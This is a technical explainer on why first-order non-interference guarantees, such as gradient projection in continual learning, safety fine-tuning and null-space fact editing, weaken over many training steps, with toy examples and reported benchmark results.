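# First-order non-interference guarantees in neural network training, and why they fail over many steps

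## What a first-order guarantee says, and what it leaves out

A first-order non-interference guarantee is a promise that, to a linear approximation, training a neural network to change in one respect will leave some other respect unchanged. People want such guarantees because they usually train a model more than once. They may teach it a second task, correct a fact it has wrong, or fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of data) to refuse fewer harmless questions, and they want everything else to stay the same. Many methods find the directions in which the weights would have to move for the protected behaviour to change, then move the weights at right angles to those directions. A two-line proof shows that this is sound for a single, very small step, but the proof does not cover the hundreds or thousands of steps in real training.

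Some vocabulary first. A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, its *weights*; a large language model has billions. Write $\theta$ for the full list, and think of it as one point in a space with as many dimensions as there are weights. A *loss* is a number that is high when the network does badly on some data and low when it does well. The *gradient* of the loss, $\nabla L(\theta)$, collects its slope with respect to each weight, so it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent, the basic training procedure, steps the other way:

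$$\theta_{s+1} = \theta_s - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_s).$$

The *learning rate* $\eta$, a small positive number, sets how far each step goes.

Non-interference involves a loss $L$, which training lowers, and a loss $P$, which measures the *protected behaviour*. The protected behaviour is the outputs or loss that training on something else should leave unchanged. *Interference* is any change in it caused by training, editing or merging aimed at something else.

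### One step

Suppose the weights move by a small amount $\Delta$. Taylor's theorem expands the protected loss at the new point:

$$P(\theta+\Delta) = P(\theta) + g^\top\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta + \dots$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of $P$ at $\theta$, and $H$ is the *Hessian* of $P$, the matrix of its second derivatives. Each entry of $H$ is the rate at which the slope along one weight changes as another weight moves. The eigenvalues of $H$ give the *curvature* of $P$ along a set of perpendicular axes. Near the bottom of a valley, $P$ rises steeply along axes with large eigenvalues and barely changes along axes with eigenvalues near zero.

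A first-order guarantee uses only the first two terms on the right and requires $g^\top\Delta$ to be zero, which means the step must be at right angles to the gradient $g$. *Gradient projection* meets this requirement by subtracting from the training gradient its component along $g$ (or in the span of several such gradients, if there are several things to protect) and stepping along what remains. Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, state as a proposition that such a step changes the loss on an old task only by an amount of order $\eta^2$. Halving the learning rate therefore reduces this change to about a quarter. The change also depends on a constant that the order notation omits, and the size of that constant determines how long the guarantee lasts.

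Sébastien Bubeck's monograph *Convex Optimization* (2014) has the standard bound. Let $\beta$ cap how fast the gradient of $P$ can change per unit of distance, which for a twice-differentiable function amounts to a cap on the size of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Then

$$\left|P(\theta+\Delta) - P(\theta) - g^\top\Delta\right| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2 .$$

The bound follows from how much the gradient can change along the straight line from $\theta$ to $\theta+\Delta$. A fraction $r$ of the way along, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most $\beta r\|\Delta\|$. Multiplying by the step length $\|\Delta\|$ and integrating over $r$ from 0 to 1 bounds the first-order error by $\frac{\beta}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$. The argument does not require $P$ to be convex. If the step is orthogonal to $g$, the first-order term is zero, so the protected loss can change by at most this amount.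 *Refresh or Realize?* (2026) proves the same inequality for a model's outputs instead of a loss. There the curvature bound limits how fast the Jacobian, the matrix with one gradient for each output, can change.

### When the protected gradient is already zero

Passing this test means very little if the model already does the protected task well. In that case $P$ is near a minimum and $g$ is close to zero, so every direction is more or less orthogonal to $g$. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) notes that on examples the network fits well, the gradient of the loss carries almost no information about the old task. Its method instead protects the gradients of the network's outputs, which do not vanish just because the answers are right.

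At a minimum, the second-order term does the damage. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, worked this out for continual learning, where a network learns tasks in sequence without access to the earlier data. They expand the first task's loss around the weights where training on that task ended. The gradient term drops out, and forgetting comes to roughly

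$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta w^\top H\,\Delta w \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta w\|^2,$$

with $\Delta w$ the total displacement during the second task and $\lambda_{\max}$ the largest eigenvalue of the first task's Hessian. Forgetting thus depends on how sharp the old minimum is and how far the weights then travel.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this on Permuted MNIST, where each task shuffles the pixels of handwritten digits differently. They trained each of two tasks either with settings that favour wide minima ("stable") or without them ("plastic"). Forgetting of the first task was 1.6 when both were stable, 4.8 when only the second was plastic, 12.5 when only the first was, and 19.4 when both were. The first task's regime mattered more, which fits a formula that uses the curvature of the first task's loss. They acknowledge that the expansion behind the formula is an assumption,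 and that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad unless the weights move only a tiny distance.

Work on language models often uses a close relative of the Hessian, the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how much the model's output distribution changes when its weights move slightly in each direction. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the standard definition in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. The matrix $F$ is the average of $gg^\top$ over responses the model samples to prompts that exercise the protected behaviour, where $g$ is the gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the weights. If the model starts out optimal for the protected behaviour, which they acknowledge is an idealization, a weight displacement $\Delta$ lowers the log-likelihood by $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F\Delta$, plus third-order terms.

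Typically a few eigenvalues of $F$ are large and most are close to zero. The directions with large eigenvalues make up the *sensitive subspace*, where small movements change the protected behaviour most. The directions that $F$ maps to zero form its *null space*, and moving along them changes nothing that $F$ measures. However, $F$ describes the model at only one setting of the weights, and it changes when the weights move.

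### Many steps, with a frozen or a refreshed projection

Now let training take $T$ steps, each of length $\ell$, so that the path has length $D = T\ell$. The change in $P$ over the run is the sum of its changes over the steps. If every step is orthogonal to the protected gradient *at the point where that step begins*, the one-step bounds add up to

$$|P(\theta_T)-P(\theta_0)| \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{s=0}^{T-1}\|\Delta_s\|^2 \;=\; \frac{\beta T\ell^2}{2} \;=\; \frac{\beta D^2}{2T}.$$

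If training covers the same distance in twice as many steps, each half as long, the bound halves. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the protected loss does not change. If the run is longer but the step length stays the same, the bound grows in proportion to $T$. The number of steps a given tolerance allows then depends on $\beta$, which is hard to estimate for a large network.

Everything hangs on the condition in italics. A *refreshed* projection meets it, by recomputing the protected gradients as the weights move. A *frozen* projection uses gradients from the start of the run and never updates them, and for that kind the sum above isn't available. What remains is the one-step bound applied to the whole displacement, as though the run had been a single giant step:

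$$|P(\theta_T)-P(\theta_0)| \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2 .$$

On a straight path the right-hand side is $\beta D^2/2$, which is $T$ times the refreshed bound. This value does not depend on the number of steps, so a smaller learning rate does not reduce it if the weights end up in the same place.

In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) keep a small store of examples from old tasks, use it to recompute the old gradients at every step, and alter only those steps that would raise an old loss to first order. They assume that the loss is locally linear and that the stored examples represent the old tasks, and they identify the recomputation as the method's bottleneck. Orthogonal Gradient Descent instead reuses gradients it stored earlier, because the first task's data are no longer available to compute current ones when the second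 task arrives. Farajtabar and colleagues argue that a heavily overparameterized network has a solution for both tasks close to the old one, so the old gradients should still be roughly right there. They also found that large learning rates hurt the method, which they attribute to steps that violate this locality assumption.

A compromise is to refresh the projection periodically. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, do this while training language models for safety, with general abilities as the protected behaviour, and test how much the interval matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the model scored 3.33% before safety training and 1.57% after training with no projection. A frozen projection did no better,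 at 1.50%. The model scored 2.91% when the projection was refreshed every ten steps and 3.35% when it was refreshed every five.

That looks like staleness, but the scores are very low and the other tests do not all show the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the frozen version scored highest, at 74.93%, compared with 72.79% for the five-step refresh. Sun and colleagues describe their guarantee as a local statement about the chosen reference losses and warn against reading it as a global one.

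There is one setting in which freezing costs nothing. If a model's outputs are linear in its weights, their gradients are the same everywhere, and a projection from the start stays right for ever. Neural networks are not linear in their weights, but some train as if they were. In this *linear* (or *lazy*) *regime* the weights move so little that the model behaves like its linear approximation throughout. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, point out that any smooth model follows its linearization for a while at the start. Laziness is the less expected case in which the two stay close until training stops. It requires the loss to fall by a large fraction while the model's derivatives barely change, and for a squared-error loss that is guaranteed when

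$$\|h(w_0)-y^*\|\;\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2} \ll 1,$$

where $h(w_0)$ is the model's initial output, $y^*$ the target, and $Dh$ and $D^2h$ the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights.

Multiplying a model's outputs by a large constant can push almost any model into this lazy regime, as long as the outputs start near zero. Even then, the explicit bound that Chizat and colleagues give for a finite run allows the gap between the model and its linearization to grow with the square of the number of iterations, though under stronger assumptions they obtain a bound that does not grow. They also found that convolutional networks of the kind used in practice could be far from lazy, and performed worse when forced to be lazy. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) notes that infinitely wide networks also have non-lazy limits, which can outperform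 the lazy ones. The linearization may hold better in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, since the weights usually end closer to where they began, but whether it holds well enough has to be measured for each model.

### An example with two weights

A toy model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, separates the effects. The protected output is $f = y - kx^2$, where $k$ sets the curvature. The correct output is zero, and the protected loss is $50f^2$. Training starts at $(0,0)$, where the protected loss is zero, and pushes $x$ upward at unit speed for a time $t$. The gradient of $f$ at the start is $(0,1)$, so to first order the push along $x$ leaves the output unchanged and there is no interference.

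(a) Suppose there is no projection and $k=0$, so the protected output is $y$, which is linear. Let the training loss be $-x-0.1xy$. Its gradient at the origin is $(-1,0)$, which has no $y$ component, so it would pass a check at the start. Once $x$ has grown, raising $y$ also lowers the training loss, so gradient descent increases $y$ at a rate of $0.1x$. Since $x$ is about $t$, $y$ grows as $0.05t^2$, and the protected loss is about $50\,(0.05t^2)^2 = 0.125t^4$, which is about 0.125 at $t=1$ and 2 at $t=2$.

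The drift in $y$ can be read off from the expansion that Springer and colleagues use for a training path,

$$\theta(t)-\theta(0) = -t\,g_L + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H_L\,g_L + O(t^3),$$

where $g_L$ and $H_L$ are the gradient and Hessian of the *training* loss at the start. The second term is an acceleration, and in the toy model it equals $(0,\,0.05t^2)$. (From a term like this they derive a fourth-power law for the loss of safety.) A frozen projection would cure case (a) completely, because it would hold $y$ at zero and $f$ along with it.

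(b) *Frozen projection, and $k=0.1$.* The projection has stored the direction $(0,1)$ and removes all movement in $y$. Now $f=-0.1t^2$ and the protected loss is $0.5t^4$, which is 0.5 at $t=1$ and 8 at $t=2$, even though every step satisfies the stored constraint exactly. Smaller steps don't help, because the path runs along the $x$ axis at any step size. The loss rises because the gradient of $f$ is $(-0.2x,\,1)$, which has turned away from the stored direction by about 11 degrees at $x=1$ and 22 degrees at $x=2$. The quadratic estimate from the starting point misses this turn and gives the protected loss as $50y^2$, which stays at zero for the whole run.

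(c) *Refreshed projection, $k=0.1$.* At each step the projection recomputes the gradient of $f$, and the weights move at right angles to it, along $(1,\,0.2x)$, with $x$ advancing 0.1 per step. The weights now roughly follow the curve $y=0.1x^2$, on which the output is exactly right. Because each step is straight, it leaves the curve slightly and adds an error of $0.1\times0.1^2=0.001$ to the output. The protected loss is about 0.005 after ten steps, at $t=1$, and about 0.02 after twenty, at $t=2$. Halving the step length halves the output error at a given $t$ and cuts the protected loss to a quarter.

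The protected loss grows as $t^4$ in both (a) and (b), because the output drifts quadratically and the loss squares the drift. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from a plot of protected loss against time. In (a), the training path bends into a fixed sensitive direction, which a frozen projection prevents completely. In (b), the path is straight but the sensitive direction rotates toward it, so a frozen projection doesn't help.

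### Five sources of failure

*Finite steps* are the mildest source, and the only one present in case (c). A lower learning rate reduces the damage but requires more steps for the same progress.

*Curvature of the training loss* invalidates any argument that relies on checking orthogonality only at the start of unconstrained training. Case (a) is the pure form of this failure.

A frozen projection fails to protect a behaviour whose sensitive directions rotate, as in case (b). Springer and colleagues call such a projection a "snapshot" solution. There is some evidence that the relevant geometry moves in language models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data changes the Fisher geometry of safety behaviour, concentrating its sharpness again in the later layers. This finding shows where the sharpness is, rather than how far a subspace has rotated.

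*An approximate or incomplete protected set* is a more mundane problem, and possibly a bigger one. The proposition from Singh and colleagues covers only old tasks whose gradients lie in the stored span, so a task outside it has no guarantee even for one small step. In its handwritten-digit experiments, Orthogonal Gradient Descent kept 200 gradients per task and protected only the correct class's output for each stored example. In the safety training by Sun and colleagues, a projection built from helpfulness data alone left the SimpleQA score at 1.94%, while one built from both helpfulness and truthfulness data brought it to 3.35%. This kind of gap allows first-order interference, so the harm can grow in proportion to the distance the weights travel, and taking shorter steps over the same distance does not reduce it.

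An optimizer that alters the projected step can undo the projection. Language-model training mostly uses Adam or AdamW, which divide each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. This scales coordinates by different amounts, which does not preserve right angles. For example, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are orthogonal, but doubling the second coordinate of $(1,-1)$ makes their inner product $-1$. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) bounds this error by the product of the two vectors' lengths and the unevenness of the scaling, so uniform scaling would introduce no error. The compression method can then move the weights back onto its constraint exactly because the constraint is an explicit budget, whereas protected behaviours rarely have a formula that can be solved this way.

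Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured the leak in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. They trained three chat models to stop refusing harmless questions that look risky, and projected the gradients from those questions out of a subspace built from harmful ones. After AdamW's scaling, the component back inside the subspace was 3.6% to 4.7% as long as the scaled gradient, about 84% to 88% less than without the projection. The leak was small, but they measured it at the end of training, and leaks that keep pointing in the same direction add up however short the steps are.

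One fix is to project the update after the optimizer scales it. This makes the step exactly orthogonal to the protected directions, but the step may no longer lower the training loss. *Geometric-disentangement Unlearning* (2025) instead defines orthogonality in the optimizer's metric, so the first-order statements still hold. With Adam, this metric changes during training as the running estimates change, which is another reason to refresh the protected directions.

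## Continual learning with orthogonal gradients

A network that learns tasks one after another, without revisiting earlier data, usually gets much worse at the earlier tasks. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. After Farajtabar and colleagues trained a small network on five Permuted MNIST tasks in turn with ordinary gradient descent, it recognised only 60.6% of the first task's digits. A network that also kept training on the earlier tasks' data recognised 93.2% of them.

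Forgetting happens because the tasks share weights. In *Distal Interference* (2024), van Deventer and Bosman work out what one small gradient step on a training example $v$ does to the output $f$ at some other input $x$. It changes the output by about

$$-\eta\;\ell'(v)\;\nabla f(x)^\top\nabla f(v),$$

where $\ell'(v)$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output at $v$. If the two gradients are orthogonal, the output at $x$ stays put to first order.

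In a lookup table, distant inputs always have orthogonal gradients because each cell has its own entry. But van Deventer and Bosman prove that any model with this property, if it can also learn at every input, needs a number of weights that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. They count two inputs as distant if at least one coordinate differs by more than a fixed amount. For practical networks, the remaining option is to change the training procedure.

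### Orthogonal Gradient Descent

Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) trains on the first task in the usual way. It then takes some of that task's examples and, for each one, computes the gradient of the network's output with respect to all the weights. A classifier has one raw score per class, so protecting every score would need one gradient per example per class. Farajtabar and colleagues keep only the gradient of the correct class's score, which worked slightly better than averaging over the classes.

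The next step makes the stored gradients perpendicular to one another. Each new one loses its components along those already in the memory, which leaves a set $v_1,\dots,v_n$ spanning the protected directions. While the second task trains, the method computes the ordinary loss gradient $g$ and removes whatever lies in that span:

$$\tilde g = g-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{g^\top v_i}{v_i^\top v_i}\,v_i .$$

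The weights then move by $-\eta\tilde g$. Since $\tilde g^\top g=\|\tilde g\|^2$, a small enough step still lowers the new task's loss, unless the projection has removed the whole gradient. When the second task ends, the method adds its gradients to the memory.

The method's main drawback is memory, because each stored gradient contains one number for every weight in the network. The network in these experiments has about 90,000 weights, so 200 gradients take 18 million numbers per task, while the 200 images would take about 157,000. For a language model with seven billion weights, 200 gradients at four bytes per number would fill 5.6 terabytes, and each further task would need as much again. The advantage of storing gradients is that nobody has to keep the old data, which may be private.

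After training on all five Permuted MNIST tasks, OGD had 79.5% accuracy on the first, avoiding somewhat more than half of the loss seen with plain training. A-GEM, a version of Gradient Episodic Memory that needs less computation because it uses a single averaged gradient for all the old tasks, reached 85.5%. OGD did much better when each of the five tasks was to tell two digits apart, with a final accuracy of 98.6% on the first task, compared with 88.2% for plain training.

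Farajtabar and colleagues acknowledge that OGD sometimes performs worse than A-GEM because it is sensitive to large learning rates. They settled on a rate of 0.001, and lower rates did not improve the results. If long steps were the main problem, shorter ones should keep helping, although a lower rate over the same number of passes also learns the new task less well. Most of the remaining forgetting probably has other causes, such as stale gradients or examples whose gradients were not stored. They mention the incomplete storage themselves, and suggest storing higher derivatives as well.

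### A no-forgetting theorem for the linear regime

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) prove in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* that OGD does not forget at all in the linear regime. Theorists describe this regime using the *neural tangent kernel*, which is the inner product $\nabla f(x)^\top\nabla f(x')$ for each pair of inputs. The same inner product appears in the formula for interference above. In the limit of infinitely wide networks, this kernel stays constant during training.

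The theorem concerns an example $x$ from an old task $k$ whose gradient is in the memory. After any later task $\tau$, the network's output on $x$ is exactly what it was at the end of task $k$. The proof is short. Let $w_j$ be the weights at the end of task $j$ and $f_j$ the network with those weights. In a linear model,

$$f_{\tau}(x)=f_k(x)+\sum_{j=k}^{\tau-1}\nabla f_j(x)^\top(w_{j+1}-w_j).$$

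Each displacement $w_{j+1}-w_j$ is a sum of projected steps, all orthogonal to the stored gradient of $x$, so every term is zero. The argument holds for any number of steps of any length.

The theorem requires $\nabla f_j(x)$, the gradient at the current weights, to equal the gradient stored in memory. Strictly, a constant kernel doesn't guarantee this, because it fixes only the lengths of the gradients and the angles between them. If all the gradients rotated together, the kernel would stay the same but the stored gradients would be out of date. Bennani and colleagues work with a linearized network, in which the gradients themselves never change. The theorem also protects only the stored examples, so protecting a whole training set requires unlimited memory.

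The first experiment varied network width and measured how much training accuracy the networks lost on the memorised examples. Wider networks lost less accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 100 classes), as the theorem predicts.

A second experiment compared OGD with a variant, OGD+, that keeps some old examples and recomputes their gradients at the end of every task. If stale gradients cause the forgetting, OGD+ should forget less. The benchmarks were 15 Permuted MNIST tasks, 15 tasks with digits rotated by increasing angles, 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, and 10 tasks from CUB200, which has 200 classes. The last two columns give the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

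| Benchmark | Weights per training example | OGD | OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| CUB200 | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Refreshing the stored gradients cut forgetting by about 40% and 50% on the two digit-recognition benchmarks. This is decent evidence that stale gradients contribute to forgetting, but the published pseudocode for OGD+ adds the fresh gradients to the stale ones instead of replacing them, so some of the gain may come from protecting more directions.

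Bennani and colleagues take the lack of any difference in the last two rows to mean that the gradients barely change in these more overparameterized settings. If so, the theorem should nearly hold there, yet the networks lost 21 and 13 points. The most likely explanation is that the theorem applies to stored examples, whereas the table measures accuracy on the whole task. The gradients may also drift during a task, and refreshing them at the end is too late to correct for that.

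A-GEM beat both variants on most benchmarks in the same paper, although it protects a much smaller space. Bennani and colleagues think this is probably because A-GEM recomputes its gradient at every step.

### Protecting a layer's inputs

Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, get a stronger guarantee by protecting something else. A layer of a network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. Suppose that later training changes the matrix by $\Delta W$, and that $\Delta W x=0$ for every input $x$ the layer received on the old task. Then

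$$(W+\Delta W)\,x = Wx+\Delta W x = Wx .$$

This is exact for a $\Delta W$ of any size, because the product is linear in $W$ and so has no Taylor remainder. It also holds for the whole network. The first layer's inputs are the old images, which never change, so its outputs don't change either. Those outputs are the second layer's inputs, so the same argument applies to each later layer. In the previous section's terms, the old inputs lie in the null space of $\Delta W$. Methods for editing facts in language models use the same algebra.

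OGD cannot guarantee that outputs on old inputs stay fixed after a finite step, because the weights of different layers multiply one another. For example, suppose a network has output $w_2w_1x$, starts from $w_1=w_2=1$, and has a single old input $x=1$. The output's gradient with respect to the weights is $(1,1)$, so OGD allows movement along $(1,-1)$. A step of $0.5\,(1,-1)$ changes the output from 1 to $1.5\times0.5=0.75$. Gradient Projection Memory would keep the output at 1, but only by freezing both weights, since each has a single input dimension and the old task uses it.

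The form of the gradient lets training satisfy the condition with little computation. For one example, the gradient with respect to $W$ is $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ is the error signal passed back from the layer above, so each row of the gradient is a multiple of the input. After each task, the method runs a sample of examples (125 for CIFAR-100) through the network and collects each layer's inputs in a matrix. A singular value decomposition finds the main directions of those inputs, which become the columns of a matrix $M$. On later tasks, each layer's gradient $G$ becomes $G-GMM^\top$, which maps any input in the span of $M$ to zero. Saha and colleagues also left out bias terms and fixed the batch-normalization parameters after the first task, because changes to either could alter old outputs.

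In practice $M$ does not hold every direction. If it did, the layers would soon have no room for new tasks. A threshold $\epsilon$ sets the fraction of the inputs' total squared length that $M$ must capture, and this brings interference back. Split an old input into a part inside the span of $M$ and a remainder $r$. The weight change removes nothing along $r$, so the layer's output moves by

$$\Delta W x=\Delta W r,\qquad \|\Delta W r\|\le\|\Delta W\|\,\|r\|.$$

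With $\epsilon=0.97$, the value for the first CIFAR-100 task, the discarded part holds up to 3% of the squared length of a typical input, or about 17% of its length. The error is proportional to $\Delta W$, so it is first-order interference. It also changes the inputs to the next layer, which may then fall outside the span that the next layer's $M$ covers.

Saha and colleagues measured $\Delta W x$ at each layer for inputs from earlier CIFAR-100 tasks, after training on the later tasks. At low thresholds, the values spread widely around zero. Raising the threshold narrowed the spread and reduced forgetting.

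At the chosen thresholds, the method's average final accuracy was 72.5% on ten CIFAR-100 tasks and 60.4% on 20 tasks from miniImageNet, a set of larger photographs, and forgetting rounded to zero on both. Training on all tasks jointly gave 79.6% and 69.5%, so forgetting does not explain the gap of seven to nine points. On ten Permuted MNIST tasks, the method averaged 93.9%, compared with 82.6% for OGD, and used about 400 times less memory.

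### Longer training and flatter minima

The Permuted MNIST experiment also tests how forgetting grows with the number of steps. Saha and colleagues trained on each task for either one pass through the data or five. With five passes instead of one, OGD's average forgetting rose from 6 points to 14, and its final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.6% despite the extra training. With Gradient Projection Memory, forgetting stayed at 3 points and accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.9%, at a learning rate ten times higher than OGD's. These results are roughly what one would expect if OGD's guarantee weakens as the weights move farther, while Gradient Projection Memory's mostly holds.

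Gradient Episodic Memory recomputes the gradients on its stored examples at every step, but its forgetting still rose from 7 points to 15 in this test. It used a learning rate a hundred times OGD's and stored a limited number of old examples, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

Bennani and colleagues compared OGD with Stable SGD, Mirzadeh and colleagues' method for finding wide minima. Stable SGD uses no projection, but it beat OGD on three of the four benchmarks, including CIFAR-100 (72.9% to 61.8%) and rotated digits (88.9% to 79.2%). It lost on Permuted MNIST, 78.2% to 85.0%. Lowering the curvature of the old loss can evidently work as well as avoiding its sensitive directions, though not on every benchmark.

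### What Adam does to a projected step

Farajtabar and colleagues and Saha and colleagues both trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, which follows the projected gradient exactly. Adam doesn't, because it scales each weight's step differently. Suppose a protected output has gradient $(1,1)$ and the projected gradient for the new task is $(1,-1)$, which is orthogonal to it. If the second weight's gradients have been ten times as large as the first's, Adam steps along $(1,-0.1)$, and

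$$(1,1)\cdot(1,-0.1)=1-0.1=0.9 .$$

The angle between the step and the protected gradient has dropped from 90 degrees to about 51, so the protected output now changes to first order.

Gradient Projection Memory has the same weakness. If $(1,-1)$ is one row of a layer's weight change and $(1,1)$ is an old input, their dot product is zero, but rescaling the row's entries by different amounts makes it nonzero, so the exact guarantee no longer holds. Farajtabar and colleagues left Adam to future work, and van Deventer and Bosman warn in general terms that optimizers that modify the update can violate orthogonality. Momentum preserves orthogonality as long as the protected set stays fixed and the running average restarts with each task, because an average of orthogonal steps is still orthogonal. Weight decay can violate it because it shrinks the weights along every direction, including the protected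 ones. These details also matter for language models, where methods that protect safety behaviour use similar projections.

### Projecting only some of the time

Singh and colleagues try to reduce the computation OGD requires by projecting only some of the steps. The order-$\eta^2$ guarantee in their proposition still holds for each projected step, for old tasks whose gradients lie in the stored span.

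In each layer, their method compares the new gradient with a few randomly chosen stored gradients and takes the highest cosine similarity. If that value is above an upper threshold, the method takes the step unchanged. If it is below a lower threshold, the method discards the step. If it is between the two, the method projects the gradient.

The rule tests only the highest sampled similarity, so the lowest can be negative even when a step is left unprojected. This contradicts Singh and colleagues' argument that the unprojected steps are safe too because even the worst sampled similarity is non-negative. Suppose the memory holds $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ and the new gradient is $(1,0)$. Its highest similarity is 1, so the step is not projected, and it raises the second task's loss as fast as any step of that length can. Testing the lowest similarity over the whole memory would make the unprojected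 steps safe.

The selective method used 155 megabytes of memory for five Permuted MNIST tasks, compared with 7,278 for OGD, but it used slightly more than OGD on CIFAR-100. The accuracy results are mixed. Over three Permuted MNIST tasks, the selective method averaged 79.4%, OGD 80.1% and plain gradient descent 80.3%, so neither kind of projection improved average accuracy. Synaptic Intelligence, an older method that penalises changes to important weights, averaged 94.3%. On ten TinyImageNet tasks, the selective method reached 26.3%, compared with 20.9% for OGD and 17.6% for plain training.

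After training on ten CIFAR-100 tasks with ordinary OGD, a large residual network scored 71.4% on the last task but only between 2.6% and 21.6% on the nine before it. The memory held at most 1,000 directions, while the network had tens of millions of weights. The proposition holds for gradients in the span of the stored directions, but that span was evidently far too small to prevent the forgetting.

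### When the projection leaves no room to learn

Protecting more directions leaves less room to learn new tasks. Saha and colleagues counted the directions that each layer had used. In their Permuted MNIST network, the second layer has 100 input dimensions. The first task used 60 of them, the second used another 22, and after six tasks all 100 were used. From the seventh task on, that layer could not change at all, and further learning depended on the layers that still had unused directions. After a network learned five unrelated image datasets, 78% of its gradient space was protected, and Saha and colleagues say that a fixed network could not learn hundreds of such tasks this way.

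Overlap between tasks can block learning even sooner. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *TRGP*, give an extreme example in which the second task keeps the first task's labels but flips the sign of every input. The flipped inputs span the same space as the originals, and the new gradient lies in that space. The projection therefore removes the whole gradient and the weights never move, although solving the second task requires changing $W$ to $-W$. If the inputs of the two tasks are orthogonal, the projection removes nothing and the new task trains without restriction.

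The example slightly overstates the projection's weakness. A single linear layer cannot give the same non-zero output for $x$ and $-x$, so no training method could satisfy both tasks with one such layer. The projection always resolves the conflict in favour of the older task. Lin and colleagues get around this by learning a separate scaling of the frozen weights for each new task. This lets related tasks reuse old features, but choosing the right scaling then requires identifying which task each input belongs to.

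Another approach is replay, which keeps some old data and trains on it again. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, point out that replay allows the network to improve on old tasks, while strict projection also rules out improvement. But even when they trained on all the old data alongside the new, accuracy on the first task fell sharply at the start of each new task before recovering. They suspected that gradient projection could prevent these dips, and ran pre-registered experiments that combined replay with the projection from Gradient Episodic Memory. The combination showed no clear and consistent benefit.

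## Editing thousands of facts inside a null space

Gradient Projection Memory keeps a layer's outputs on old inputs fixed by allowing only weight changes that map those inputs to zero. Researchers use the same idea to correct facts in language models, sometimes making 10,000 edits one after another. Within a layer, the guarantee holds for weight changes of any size, but the edited models still break down.

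### A layer as a lookup table

Language models contain feed-forward blocks, each with two weight matrices. The first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the representation of a word into a long vector $k$. The second matrix, $W$, turns $k$ into the block's output, $v=Wk$. *Locate-then-edit* methods treat $W$ as a lookup table in which the *key* $k$ encodes a subject and a relation ("the capital of France is") and the *value* $v$ encodes the answer. The "locate" step is a search for the layers that matter most for recalling facts. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, these methods usually change layers 4 to 8.

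To change a fact, the editor first searches for a value that makes the model give the new answer, then alters $W$ so that the key retrieves it. Let the columns of $K_1$ be the keys of the new facts, $V_1$ their new values, and $K_0$ the keys whose values should stay the same. MEMIT, a widely used method, chooses the change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_1-V_1\|^2+\lambda\|\Delta K_0\|^2 .$$

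The first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the disturbance to the old ones. This is a least-squares problem with an explicit solution,

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\left(\lambda K_0K_0^\top+K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1},\qquad R=V_1-WK_1 .$$

Nobody can list everything a model knows, so $K_0$ usually comes from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia.

Most experiments use CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts to insert. *Efficacy* is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. *Specificity*, or locality, measures interference with questions that replace the edited subject with a closely related one (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*). For instance, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a question might ask where another Paris landmark is. Both scores compare two candidate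 answers, so a model producing nonsense would get about 50%.

### AlphaEdit's guarantee

MEMIT discourages disturbance to old facts, whereas Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to rule it out. They compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$, keep those whose eigenvalue is zero as the columns of a matrix $U$, and form the projector $P=UU^\top$. This maps every preserved key to zero, so $PK_0=0$. If every update has the form $\Delta_tP$, then after any number of edits

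$$\Big(W+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_tP\Big)K_0 = WK_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\,(PK_0)=WK_0 .$$

As with Gradient Projection Memory, the updates can be of any size. The projector can stay frozen because changing $W$ doesn't alter its input keys. Curvature within the layer therefore cannot explain a failure. The possible explanations are that $P$ does not map the preserved keys to zero, that the Wikipedia sample misses knowledge that matters, or that edits in other layers change the keys.

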